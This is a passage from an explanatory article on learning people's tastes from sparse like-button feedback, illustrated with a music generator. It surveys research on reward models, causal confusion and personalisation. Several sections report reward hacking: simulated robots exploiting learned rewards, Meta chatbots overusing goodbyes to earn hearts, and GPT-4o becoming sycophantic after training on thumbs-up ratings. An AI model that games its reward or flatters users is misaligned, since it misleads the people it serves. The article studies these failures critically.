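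| Liked, passive | 1 | 0 | nothing | 45% | 47.4% |
| Disliked, passive | 0 | 0 | nothing | 45% | 47.4% |

Only the first group is visible. A dislike button would reveal some of the disliked songs too, but ImplicitRM assumes there isn't one.

For a silent item, the probability of each group follows from p and e:

- Disliked, active: (1 − p)e / (1 − pe)
- Liked, passive: p(1 − e) / (1 − pe)
- Disliked, passive: (1 − p)(1 − e) / (1 − pe)

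The method uses two small neural networks, which take a language model's numerical summary of each prompt and reply as input. One network estimates p and the other estimates e. Training repeats three steps:

1. Use the current estimates of p and e to calculate the group probabilities for each silent item.
2. Hold those probabilities fixed and train the preference network on them. A silent song with a 47% chance of being in the "liked, passive" group counts as 47% of a like and 53% of a dislike.
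3. Train the propensity network in the same way, with each silent item counting as partly active and partly passive.

The researchers prove that if the group probabilities are correct, the preference network's training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would use if they knew every preference. But correct group probabilities depend on p and e, which the method is trying to find, and the theorem doesn't show that training will find their correct values.

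The derivation also assumes that, for a given item, whether a person is disposed to act doesn't depend on whether they like it. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the log shows nothing for a disliked item whether or not the person is disposed to act.

### How well ImplicitRM works

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated chatbot replies. The table gives R² on replies with known ratings, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average:

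| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating silence as dislike, which several older methods also avoid doing. A competing method had a lower mean absolute error, another common measure, than ImplicitRM on two of the three datasets.

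The reward models were also used to train chatbots. One version of the Qwen chatbot, when trained with ImplicitRM, gave safe replies to 88% of the prompts in WildGuardMix, compared with 77% when silence counted as dislike and 84% with the best competing method.

However, the silence in these experiments was simulated. The datasets contain explicit ratings. The researchers split these into likes and dislikes at the median, then hid likes at random until a chosen share remained visible, so every liked reply in a dataset had the same chance of staying visible, whatever its features. The experiments test whether the method can recognise likes among silent items, but not whether it can handle a listener who presses the button more often for fast songs than for slow ones.

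In one test, the researchers stopped the propensity network from learning, and R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. They take this as evidence that propensities varied between items. But the simulation gave all liked replies the same propensity, so the fall may only mean that the untrained network's overall propensity level was wrong.

The simulated users also gave feedback unusually often. The researchers varied the visible share of likes from 10% to 90%, whereas Google's developers rated only 0.6% of turns.

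### Can the log separate taste from propensity?

The log shows only the product of p and e, and many pairs of numbers have the same product. All of these listeners would produce likes on 5% of fast songs and 1% of slow songs:

| Fast songs liked | Propensity, fast | Slow songs liked | Propensity, slow | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 2% | no preference |
| 5% | 100% | 1% | 100% | prefers fast |
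| 25% | 20% | 5% | 20% | prefers fast |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 2% | prefers slow |

No amount of further listening would distinguish them. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, call the problem "ill-defined" for this reason. They point out that a model like the one in the second row, which assumes people always press the button when they like something, can fit the log perfectly and still be wrong.

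ImplicitRM's training steps don't resolve this. In a simplified version with one value of p and one of e for each tempo, further training changes nothing once their product matches the log, so the result depends on the starting values. If all the values start at 50%, p and e stay equal for each tempo and settle at the square root of that tempo's like rate. The learner then estimates that the listener likes 22% of fast songs and 10% of slow ones. The full method pools information across similar items, which rules out some wrong answers. But swapping its two networks leaves the equations unchanged, so a good fit can't show which network has learned the listener's taste.

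*Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proves that this swap can be the only ambiguity left. If p and e both follow logistic formulas, the log determines the two formulas but not which one describes preference. To choose, they assume that preference has the larger coefficients. The theorem requires a formula that holds for every value of continuous features, so it doesn't help when songs are simply fast or slow.

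Bekker and colleagues instead assume that propensity depends on fewer features than taste does. If it depends only on tempo, for example, all the fast songs a listener likes have the same propensity. Estimating that propensity still requires further information, such as a group of songs that the listener is certain to like. Suppose a listener likes every song by one singer, and presses the like button on 10% of the fast ones and 2% of the slow ones. Those percentages are the propensities for fast and slow songs. But it is hard to know that the listener likes all of that singer's songs.

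### Asking about random songs

Propensities are much easier to estimate if some listeners give verdicts on songs they didn't choose. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues collected such verdicts in 2006 from users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, for *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2007). They asked each of the 35,786 participants to rate ten songs, drawn at random from a set of 1,000, from one to five stars. They compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the participants had already given to songs from the same set during normal use.

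Four- and five-star ratings were several times less common among the random songs. From 400 of these participants, the researchers estimated how likely a song was to have a rating in Yahoo's normal records, depending on how many stars the listener would give it:

| Listener's opinion | Chance of a rating in normal use |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
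| 5 stars | 22.5% |

These figures combine the chance of hearing a song with the chance of rating it. In a survey, 78% of participants said they "very often" rated songs they hated, compared with 37% for songs they felt neutral about and 94% for songs they loved. So the figure for one-star songs is probably low partly because LaunchCast, which chose music to match users' ratings, rarely played them.

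The survey also suggests that people are more likely to rate a song the more strongly they feel about it. A feature that a listener only tolerates could therefore make them less likely to press like, even if they would still call the song good.

The researchers used normal ratings to predict the ratings of random songs. A model that ignored the missing ratings was wrong by 1.21 stars on average, and one that used the propensities in the table was wrong by 0.71. When the model had to learn the propensities itself, it did much worse than with the fixed values, even when it started with a strong assumption that those values were right. It attributed almost all the missing ratings to two-star opinions. This is the same ambiguity as in the example of the fast and slow songs, here in data from real listeners.

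A few hundred people's verdicts on random songs were enough to improve predictions for thousands of others. However, the participants were volunteers, and a radio service's propensities from 2006 won't apply to a song generator. The generator's developers could run the same kind of study.

The system could also ask the listener for verdicts. Even when the propensity is known exactly, an estimate from a log of 1,000 slow songs of the share this listener likes has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Asking about ten slow songs chosen at random would give the same precision if the listener gave a verdict on every one.

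## When the wrong feature gets the credit

A learner can have a verdict on every song and still credit the wrong feature. This can happen in at least four ways.

A listener who likes a driving rhythm may seem to like female voices instead, if the songs with that rhythm are usually sung by women.

The feature that earned the like can also be missing from the learner's list. If a listener likes a warm bass, but the list has no entry for bass and a warm bass usually comes with breathy vocals, the learner will credit the vocals.

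A list of features can leave out much of what people respond to. For *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) collected 300,000 choices from users of Google's music generator MusicLM, who typed a request, heard two 20-second clips and could give one a trophy. The researchers also had automatic scores for how well each clip matched the request and how clean it sounded. Users chose the better match 51.6% of the time and the cleaner clip 53.3% of the time, against 50% by chance. A reward model trained on the audio predicted their choices 60% of the time, so users were responding to something that neither score captured. Many of the choices it missed may reflect noise or differences in taste, since the research team's own preferences agreed with the users' in only 60% of the 156 comparisons they checked.

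Two features may matter only together. Another listener likes a female voice over a driving rhythm and a male voice over a slow one, but dislikes the other two combinations. If all four combinations are equally common, this listener likes half the songs with each rhythm and half the songs with each voice. A learner that scores features one at a time will give no weight to rhythm or voice, although together they decide every verdict.

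Finally, the occasion can cause the like. Suppose a listener is in a good mood on Friday evenings and likes most of what they hear, and the service plays dance music then. The learner attributes those likes to the dance beat. Self-written requests cause the same kind of confounding, but in the earlier example it hid a real preference, while here it leads the learner to infer a preference the listener doesn't have.

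### Accurate reward models, failing robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of these errors. Its three main tasks use simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, the robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

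A formula defined the true reward for each task. The researchers took a robot that already did the task well, mixed in different amounts of random movement, and recorded 324 attempts of varying quality. They used the formula to pick the better attempt in each of the 52,326 possible pairs and trained a reward model on these choices. A new robot then practised for a million steps to maximise its score from the reward model. For comparison, another robot practised with the true reward.

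| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after practising with the reward model | Success after practising with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Through practice, the robots found behaviour that the reward model scored very highly. In Feeding, the robot trained on the reward model got an average score of 277 from it, but earned −27 by the true reward. The better robot got only 124 from the reward model, but earned 129 by the true reward.

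The errors came from patterns in the recorded attempts. In Feeding, nearly every attempt approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model rewarded movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so it gave even higher scores for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In Reacher, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin very fast, even though the reward model had correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach in the recorded attempts.

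Unlike GenJam's failed neural networks, these reward models passed a standard accuracy test and failed only once a robot tried to maximise their scores.

The researchers then varied the conditions one at a time, and several of their experiments correspond to the errors with songs:

- **Companion features.** The reward model's input included joint angles and speeds that had no effect on the true reward. Removing these distractor features greatly improved performance in Reacher. It didn't help in Feeding, where the main error involved the spoon's position, which did matter.
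- **A missing cause.** In a separate set of Feeding runs, a reward model with full information led to 97% success. When the researchers removed the information about the food from its input, success fell to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without this information, so the task itself didn't require it.
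- **Features that matter together.** A scratch counted only if the tool touched the right spot, had moved since the last contact and didn't press too hard. The reward model had all of this information but never learned the combination, even with more data, a larger network and no distractors. Adding a single feature for "scratched" improved performance dramatically.

Noisy choices also made the robot perform much worse. In one experiment, a simulated person chose the worse attempt in just under 3% of pairs, and collecting more pairs with the same error rate seemed to worsen the robot's performance. A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to the behaviour it produced. Some models that were 99.5% accurate led to worse behaviour than others that were 98.5% accurate.

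The reward was easier to learn in a task with a simpler goal, where a simulated animal had to run and the true reward depended almost entirely on its forward speed. With at least 7,140 pairs, the learned reward was roughly right. The taste of a listener who cares about one obvious feature may be similarly easy to learn.

### Why generating is riskier than predicting

Crediting the wrong feature can be nearly harmless until a generator acts on the error. Suppose songs vary in rhythmic drive and vocal brightness, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The listener cares only about drive and likes songs with more of it than average, but the learner credits only brightness. If both features follow bell curves, the learner still predicts 86% of verdicts correctly.

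A recommender that uses this learner does well on existing songs even though it relies on the wrong feature, because songs with very bright voices nearly always have plenty of drive. If it picks the song with the brightest voice out of 100 existing songs, that song's drive will average about 2.3, compared with 2.5 if it picked by drive directly.

A generator can raise the brightness to 5 and leave the rhythm alone. The result has a higher predicted utility than almost any existing song, but its rhythm is no better than average, so the listener likes only half of the songs made this way. If the listener also dislikes shrill voices, they may like even fewer. The learner couldn't have discovered that dislike from the earlier verdicts because none of those songs had such a bright voice.

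Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. Cideron and colleagues saw it when they trained MusicLM to maximise their reward model's score. The training helped at first, and expert raters preferred the new version's clips to the original's in 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, even though the reward model was only 60% accurate. But over-optimisation began within 2,000 training steps, and pushing the score too far could drastically reduce how well the music matched the request. The researchers chose which version to keep partly by listening to the results.

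Maximising a score also removes variety. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that, for any reward, an unrestrained generator scores best by producing a single output, because adding any lower-scoring output reduces the average. Developers usually penalise moving too far from the original generator. Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty, using a second network to estimate how far the robot's behaviour had moved from the recorded attempts. The robot exploited that network's errors too and performed even worse.

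Music developers still use learned preference scores. The system in *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) ranks its own samples by an equal blend of a preference score and a score for matching the request, then trains on the top tenth. The matching score gives some protection against errors in the preference score, but only those that make the music match the request less well.

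### How the songs become narrower

When a generator acts on a wrong guess, it also changes the evidence that the learner gets next. Take the listener who likes a warm bass and the learner that has no feature for bass. Suppose the generator puts a warm bass under 80% of breathy voices and 20% of other voices, and the listener likes exactly the songs that have it. The generator makes 100 songs in each round:

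| Round | Songs with breathy voices | Songs with other voices | Breathy songs liked | Other songs liked | All songs liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 80% | none made | 80% |
| 4 (extremely breathy) | 100 | 0 | 50% | none made | 50% |

In round 1, the listener likes far more of the breathy songs, so the generator makes mostly those. The overall like rate rises to 74% and then 80%, which looks like confirmation. But the evidence about other voices disappears. Round 2 has only ten songs with other voices, so the estimate of their like rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and round 3 gives no estimate.

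In round 4, the generator makes the voices breathier than any the listener has heard. Suppose these voices mostly suit quiet songs, and only half of those have a warm bass. The like rate falls to 50%. A sensible learner would go back to the voices from round 3, but it would still credit the voice instead of the bass. The like rate would return to 80% and stay there, although the listener would like every song with a warm bass, whatever the voice.

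If bass were on the learner's list, round 3 would reveal the mistake, because the listener liked all 80 songs with a warm bass and none of the 20 without one. But a generator can hide a mistake even when the right feature is on the list. If the learner credits both driving rhythms and female vocals, the generator may stop making songs with only one of them, which violates latent positivity. The learner then gets no data showing that only the rhythm mattered.

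Researchers have studied similar loops in recommenders. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) gives mathematical conditions under which repeated exposure drives a person's interests to extremes, but notes that experiments have produced conflicting results on how much this happens. *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020) found that the products a shopping service showed users became very slightly less varied over time. The narrowing could be greater with a generator, which isn't limited to an existing catalogue.

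### Does fresh feedback fix it?

Continuing to collect verdicts on whatever the generator now makes doesn't always fix this. Tien and colleagues tried it for 50 rounds. In each round, they recorded ten new attempts by the latest robot, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and continued training both the reward model and the robot. The reward model stayed accurate on new pairs, but the robot still performed badly.

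Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, had more success with chatbots. A large reward model stood in for the person, and much smaller reward models were trained to predict its choices. In each of four rounds, the chatbot wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts, and the large model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new small reward model and used it to train the chatbot. In the first round, the chatbot's true score eventually fell below zero as it moved further from its original behaviour. By the fourth round, this no longer happened under the better procedures.

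The researchers got the best results by keeping the data from every round and restarting the chatbot from its original version each time. When they instead continued from the previous round's chatbot, it couldn't recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. This may partly explain why fresh feedback didn't help Tien and colleagues' robots, which also continued from their earlier training.

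For songs, this suggests keeping the varied examples from the first round and going back to a generator that can still make other voices. This isn't a complete solution, because even with the best procedure, the gains became small after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. A learner that has no way to represent bass also can't learn from old songs that bass is important.

Choosing the comparisons carefully may help too. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid-world tasks with deliberate spurious features. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is a reliable sign of success, but an agent that learns to seek calm water can get it by stopping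 anywhere. In the other three tasks, a feature such as the goal's location or a key's colour usually stays the same in training, then varies in testing.

Their method, IMPEC, picks the recording whose rank would be most informative about the reward, then finds its place in a full ranking by requesting comparisons. One placement implies many other comparisons, because a recording that beats the tenth-best also beats everything below it. In a task where the agent also had to avoid lava, IMPEC's average return was 17.7. Standard training averaged 8.7 because in some runs the agent learned to pursue the spurious goal. The evidence for IMPEC is modest, with five runs per task, and every method did badly on one of the six tasks. Chen and colleagues also kept the noise in the choices low, and warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to it.

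### Separating causes inside a reward model

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes a method designed to keep spurious features out of a chatbot's reward model without anyone having to name them. A language model summarises each prompt and reply as a long list of numbers. The method converts this summary into two shorter lists, one of 128 numbers meant to hold the features that cause people's preferences, and one of 512 meant to hold everything else, such as length or style. The reward model uses only the 128-number list.

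During training, a separate model learns to predict people's choices from the second list, while the rest of the system learns to make that prediction as hard as possible. Other parts of the training objective limit how much information each list carries and require the two lists together to reproduce the original summary.

To test the method, the researchers planted a spurious feature by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred replies in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. A model that chose the reply with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would get 80% of the training pairs right. A standard reward model gets fewer right by judging the replies themselves, so training favored the shortcut. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected replies.

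Training with the planted phrase lowered the standard reward model's accuracy from 70.6% to 59.2%, but lowered the new method's only from 72.3% to 70.6%. Two older methods that require developers to specify the spurious feature in advance reached 66.7% and 67.1%. The new method's scores on mathematics problems also varied much less with answer length.

The gains carried over to training. A model trained with the new method solved 74.0% of mathematics problems like those in its training data, compared with 67.8% for a model trained with the standard reward model. On less familiar problems, it solved 89.6%, compared with 83.1%. The best competing method came close, at 72.5% and 88.5%.

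It is less clear that the first list contains only causes. The separate predictor pushes useful information out of the second list, and a phrase that accompanies people's choices helps predict them even if it doesn't cause them. The limit on information may reduce the reward model's reliance on such a phrase, but it doesn't identify causes directly. The method could also use the 20% of preferred replies that lacked the phrase. If every preferred reply had contained it and no rejected reply had, showing that it was irrelevant would have taken evidence beyond those choices, such as people's stated reasons or pairs of replies that differ only in the phrase.

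### Meta's Love reactions

Meta has tested what happens when a public chatbot learns from binary feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the feedback was the Love reaction, a heart that users can add by pressing and holding a message.

The researchers argue that developers usually train chatbots on the judgements of expert annotators, whose priorities may differ from those of ordinary users. Hearts come from users, have a clear positive meaning and, though rare, are numerous enough at Meta's scale. They are also linked to retention. A 10-percentage-point higher share of messages with a heart on a new user's first day went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

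This analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day. But people who left hearts may have been more likely to stay anyway, so the analysis doesn't show that earning more hearts would make users stay.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart, using a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. They then used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often real users gave hearts when they tried those versions. None of the ten had been trained directly to earn hearts.

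Next, they trained three chatbots that differed only in how much weight the training gave to hearts, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. Each answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
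| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%.

The chatbots trained for hearts became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The one with the highest weight began to overuse sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. In another example, a chatbot trained for hearts answered a greeting by telling the user how nice it had been to chat.

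Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. Users probably left the heart because they liked the conversation, and the goodbye happened to come at the end. Crediting the goodbye is the same error as crediting a dance beat for a good mood on Friday.

The reward model still predicted the increase in hearts broadly correctly. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two chatbots trained on it, within the uncertainty of the actual increases in hearts. But we can't tell how many of the extra hearts came from the goodbyes. Many may have come from the warmer tone, since the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

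The correlation of 0.95 gave no warning of the goodbyes because it was measured on chatbots that had not been optimized to raise the score. Similarly, a learner that credits bright voices instead of driving rhythms can still predict a person's verdicts on existing songs, because the two features go together in those songs.

Han and colleagues anticipated a credit assignment problem. Comparing two replies to the same prompt cancels out the effect of the earlier conversation, but a heart on a single reply could be due to the reply or the conversation. To see how much this matters, they took a dataset of paired replies, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it positive or negative. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at ranking replies than one trained on the pairs.

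That result is encouraging about binary feedback, but the experiment left out the main difficulty, which is that real users are more likely to give a heart after a pleasant conversation, whatever the last reply contains. In the experiment, the researchers kept a reply at random, so each conversation was equally likely to end with a positive or a negative label, and the label didn't depend on the conversation.

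The researchers don't claim that hearts measure true satisfaction, and they recommend combining the reward model with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They found that lowering the weight on hearts effectively limited the problem. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply scores well on helpfulness, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

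### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with users.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

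The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change, including the ratings, had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post measures how much each change contributed, so the case is weaker evidence about binary feedback than Meta's experiment, where the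 chatbots differed only in the weight given to hearts.

GPT-4o's error may have been of a different kind. Meta's chatbot probably credited goodbyes for hearts that pleasant conversations had earned, but users may have given GPT-4o many of its thumbs-up because it agreed with them. If so, the model credited the right feature, and better credit assignment wouldn't have fixed the problem, which was that people's immediate approval was a poor measure of what was good for them.

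OpenAI's tests before the release also relied partly on immediate approval. The update did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking future releases over such concerns, even when user tests look good.

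## Using other people's tastes to fill the gaps

A music service may have ten verdicts from a new listener and millions from everyone else. The other people's verdicts show which preferences tend to go together, though they can't show what this listener thinks. If most people who enjoy a driving rhythm also enjoy an electronic bass, a like for a song with a driving rhythm is some evidence that the listener would enjoy the bass too.

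In Bayesian terms, the service uses other listeners to set the prior. The earlier probit example started with independent weights. Suppose instead that the weights on driving rhythm and electronic bass have a correlation of 0.6 across the population. A new listener likes a song with a driving rhythm but no electronic bass. The mean weight rises from 0 to 0.56 for the rhythm and from 0 to 0.34 for the bass. The probability that the listener enjoys electronic bass rises from 50% to 64%, so guessing that they do would still be wrong for more than a third of the people who like that song.

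Other listeners' tastes can also help divide credit between features that one person's verdicts can't separate. If a driving rhythm and a female voice always occur together in the songs a person hears, only the sum of their weights affects the verdicts. Suppose the sum is 2. Other people have heard the two features separately, and they differ a lot in how much they care about the rhythm (a standard deviation of 2) and little in how much they care about the voice (0.5). If the two weights are independent across people and each averages zero, the best estimate is 1.88 for the rhythm and 0.12 for the voice. That is about right for most people, but almost entirely wrong for an unusual listener who cares only about the voice, and more likes for songs with both features won't correct it.

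### A few dimensions of taste

Estimating a correlation for every pair of features would take a lot of data. Most methods assume instead that people's tastes differ along a small number of shared dimensions. The predicted utility of a song for listener u is then

r_u = e·V·w_u

Here e is a list of d numbers describing the song, V is a table with d rows and K columns that all listeners share, and w_u is a list of K numbers for this listener. Each column of V is one dimension of taste and assigns a weight to every feature. Multiplying V by w_u gives the listener's feature weights, the w of the additive model. The model is called low-rank because it assumes that everyone's weights are mixtures of the same K columns.

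*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for chatbot replies, with d = 4,096 and K = 8. The 4,096 numbers are a language model's internal summary of each reply. Separate weights for 1,000 people would mean 4,096,000 unknowns. The shared table has 32,768 entries and the 1,000 people add eight each, for a total of 40,768, about 1% as many. Once the table is fixed, a new person adds only eight unknowns.

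Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, also splits each person's position into an average and a deviation:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The average w̄ is the same for everyone. A penalty keeps the deviation δ_u small unless the person's own choices justify a larger one, so someone with no history gets the average taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the same split for generated images and recommends it especially when each user has compared only a few pairs.

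But if none of the eight dimensions separates male from female singers, the model can't represent a listener who cares about that difference, no matter how many verdicts the listener gives.

### Why the dimensions need not mean anything

It is tempting to name the dimensions and read a listener's position as a description of their taste. But different sets of dimensions can give exactly the same predictions. Take four features and a listener whose weights on them are 2, 2, −1 and −1:

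| Dimension | Driving rhythm | Electronic bass | Acoustic guitar | Breathy vocals | Listener's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First version* | | | | | |
| Dance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Acoustic | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| *Second version* | | | | | |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dance over acoustic | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |

In the first version, the listener likes dance music and dislikes acoustic music. In the second, the listener mildly likes everything and strongly prefers dance to acoustic. Both versions give the same four weights, so no verdict could be evidence for one over the other.

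The same is true in general. For any K × K matrix R that has an inverse,

(VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = V·w_u

A learner can therefore transform V and w together without changing any prediction. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable R can make a column resemble any concept. They interpret only the product V·w_u, which the transformation does not change.

Low-Rank Reward Modeling (LoRe), which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires each person's K numbers to be non-negative and add up to one. One dimension then can't describe people with opposite tastes, because nobody can have a negative position on it. In a test with simulated users and one dimension, LoRe predicted 51% of choices, about the same as guessing. Reward Basis Decomposition, which allows negative positions, predicted 89%.

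Even the product V·w can be hard to interpret. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to two separate halves of 941 people, the shared weights pointed in quite different directions (a cosine similarity of 0.37, where 1 means the same direction). Yet the two sets of weights gave scores with a correlation of 0.92, and they predicted the second half's choices about equally well (within 0.2 percentage points). Naming the directions was also unreliable. To find the direction for a concept, the researchers had a language model write pairs of replies that differed in that concept. For "repetition", pairs written by two different language models gave partly opposed directions.

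Comparisons still don't determine the overall level of the scores, and *PerSPL* (2026) notes that in a personal model this level can shift separately for each person and each request.

### Two results from one dataset

Two studies of the same dataset seem to disagree about whether the personal part of such a model helps. The dataset, Community Alignment, contains choices by about 15,000 people in five countries, who picked the best of four chatbot replies. The replies came from a language model instructed to express diverse values, so the dataset should be a good place to find differences between people.

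In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) first identified what people disagreed about. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each pair of replies with a few active features out of 32, and had a language model name the features. Then they estimated how much each feature's weight varied from person to person. The most divisive feature was whether a reply used paragraphs instead of a list. Its weight averaged −0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

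The researchers fitted a general model to the people who had given the fewest judgements. For each of the others, they adjusted only the weight the model gave to paragraphs, based on 1 to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved predictions on the person's remaining conversations, raising AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) by up to 1.1% with 16 conversations. With few conversations, the gain was larger if the researchers picked those where the replies differed most in their use of paragraphs.

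Eldagla and colleagues fitted a model to 200 people, who typically had 225 comparisons each, and let each person deviate from a shared average on all eight dimensions. The model was three percentage points more accurate on held-out choices than the general-purpose reward model it started from, but the whole gain came from the shared average. The personal terms changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero. Removing the penalty on the deviations didn't change this result, nor did keeping only people with at least 250 comparisons.

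They also fitted the shared part to 140 people and tried to adapt it to the other 60:

| Comparisons from the new person | Accuracy with the shared average | Accuracy after adapting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The loss at five comparisons could be chance, but adapting didn't help at any of the four sizes.

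A null result like this could mean that the method can't detect personal taste. To check, the researchers simulated 60 users with known preferences, who disagreed on 37% of the pairs of replies. One set of weights for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while weights fitted to each user predicted 91%. They also planted opposite preferences in two groups of people in PRISM, another dataset of real conversations, where a typical person had only about 15 comparisons. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the method finds personal differences when they are large and take the form it assumes. It could still miss weaker differences, or ones that the language model's summary represents differently.

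The studies differ in ways that could account for the results:

| | Movva and colleagues | Eldagla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a reply | 32 features, most with names | 4,096 unnamed numbers |
| What varies between people | the weight on one feature | the position on eight dimensions |
| People who supply the shared part | those with few judgements | 140 people |
| People tested | those with many judgements | 60 others |
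| Data from each person tested | 1 to 16 conversations | 5 to 50 comparisons |
| Result | AUC up by as much as 1.1% | no gain in accuracy |

Sixteen conversations supply at least as much evidence as the larger budgets in the second study, because one choice among four replies gives three comparisons and a conversation can include several choices. The number of unknowns probably matters more than the amount of data. Sixteen conversations can be enough to learn something useful about one weight, especially one on which people differ greatly. With eight unknowns, the errors in seven unhelpful ones can cancel the benefit of the eighth. The eight dimensions may also not have included one for paragraphs, since the fit favours dimensions that predict everybody's choices.

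Movva and colleagues also had the advantage of choosing the feature after seeing how much people disagreed about it, and the people in that analysis probably overlapped with those in the test. The choice looks reliable, because separate halves of the annotators ranked the features similarly by divisiveness. But the gain is small and applies to the single best candidate.

Together, the results suggest that a system should assume average taste for most features and personalise only those on which people are known to differ. A song generator might assume that a new listener wants clean sound, as nearly everyone does, and use the first verdicts to learn whether they want vocals.

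### The bug in LoRe's figures

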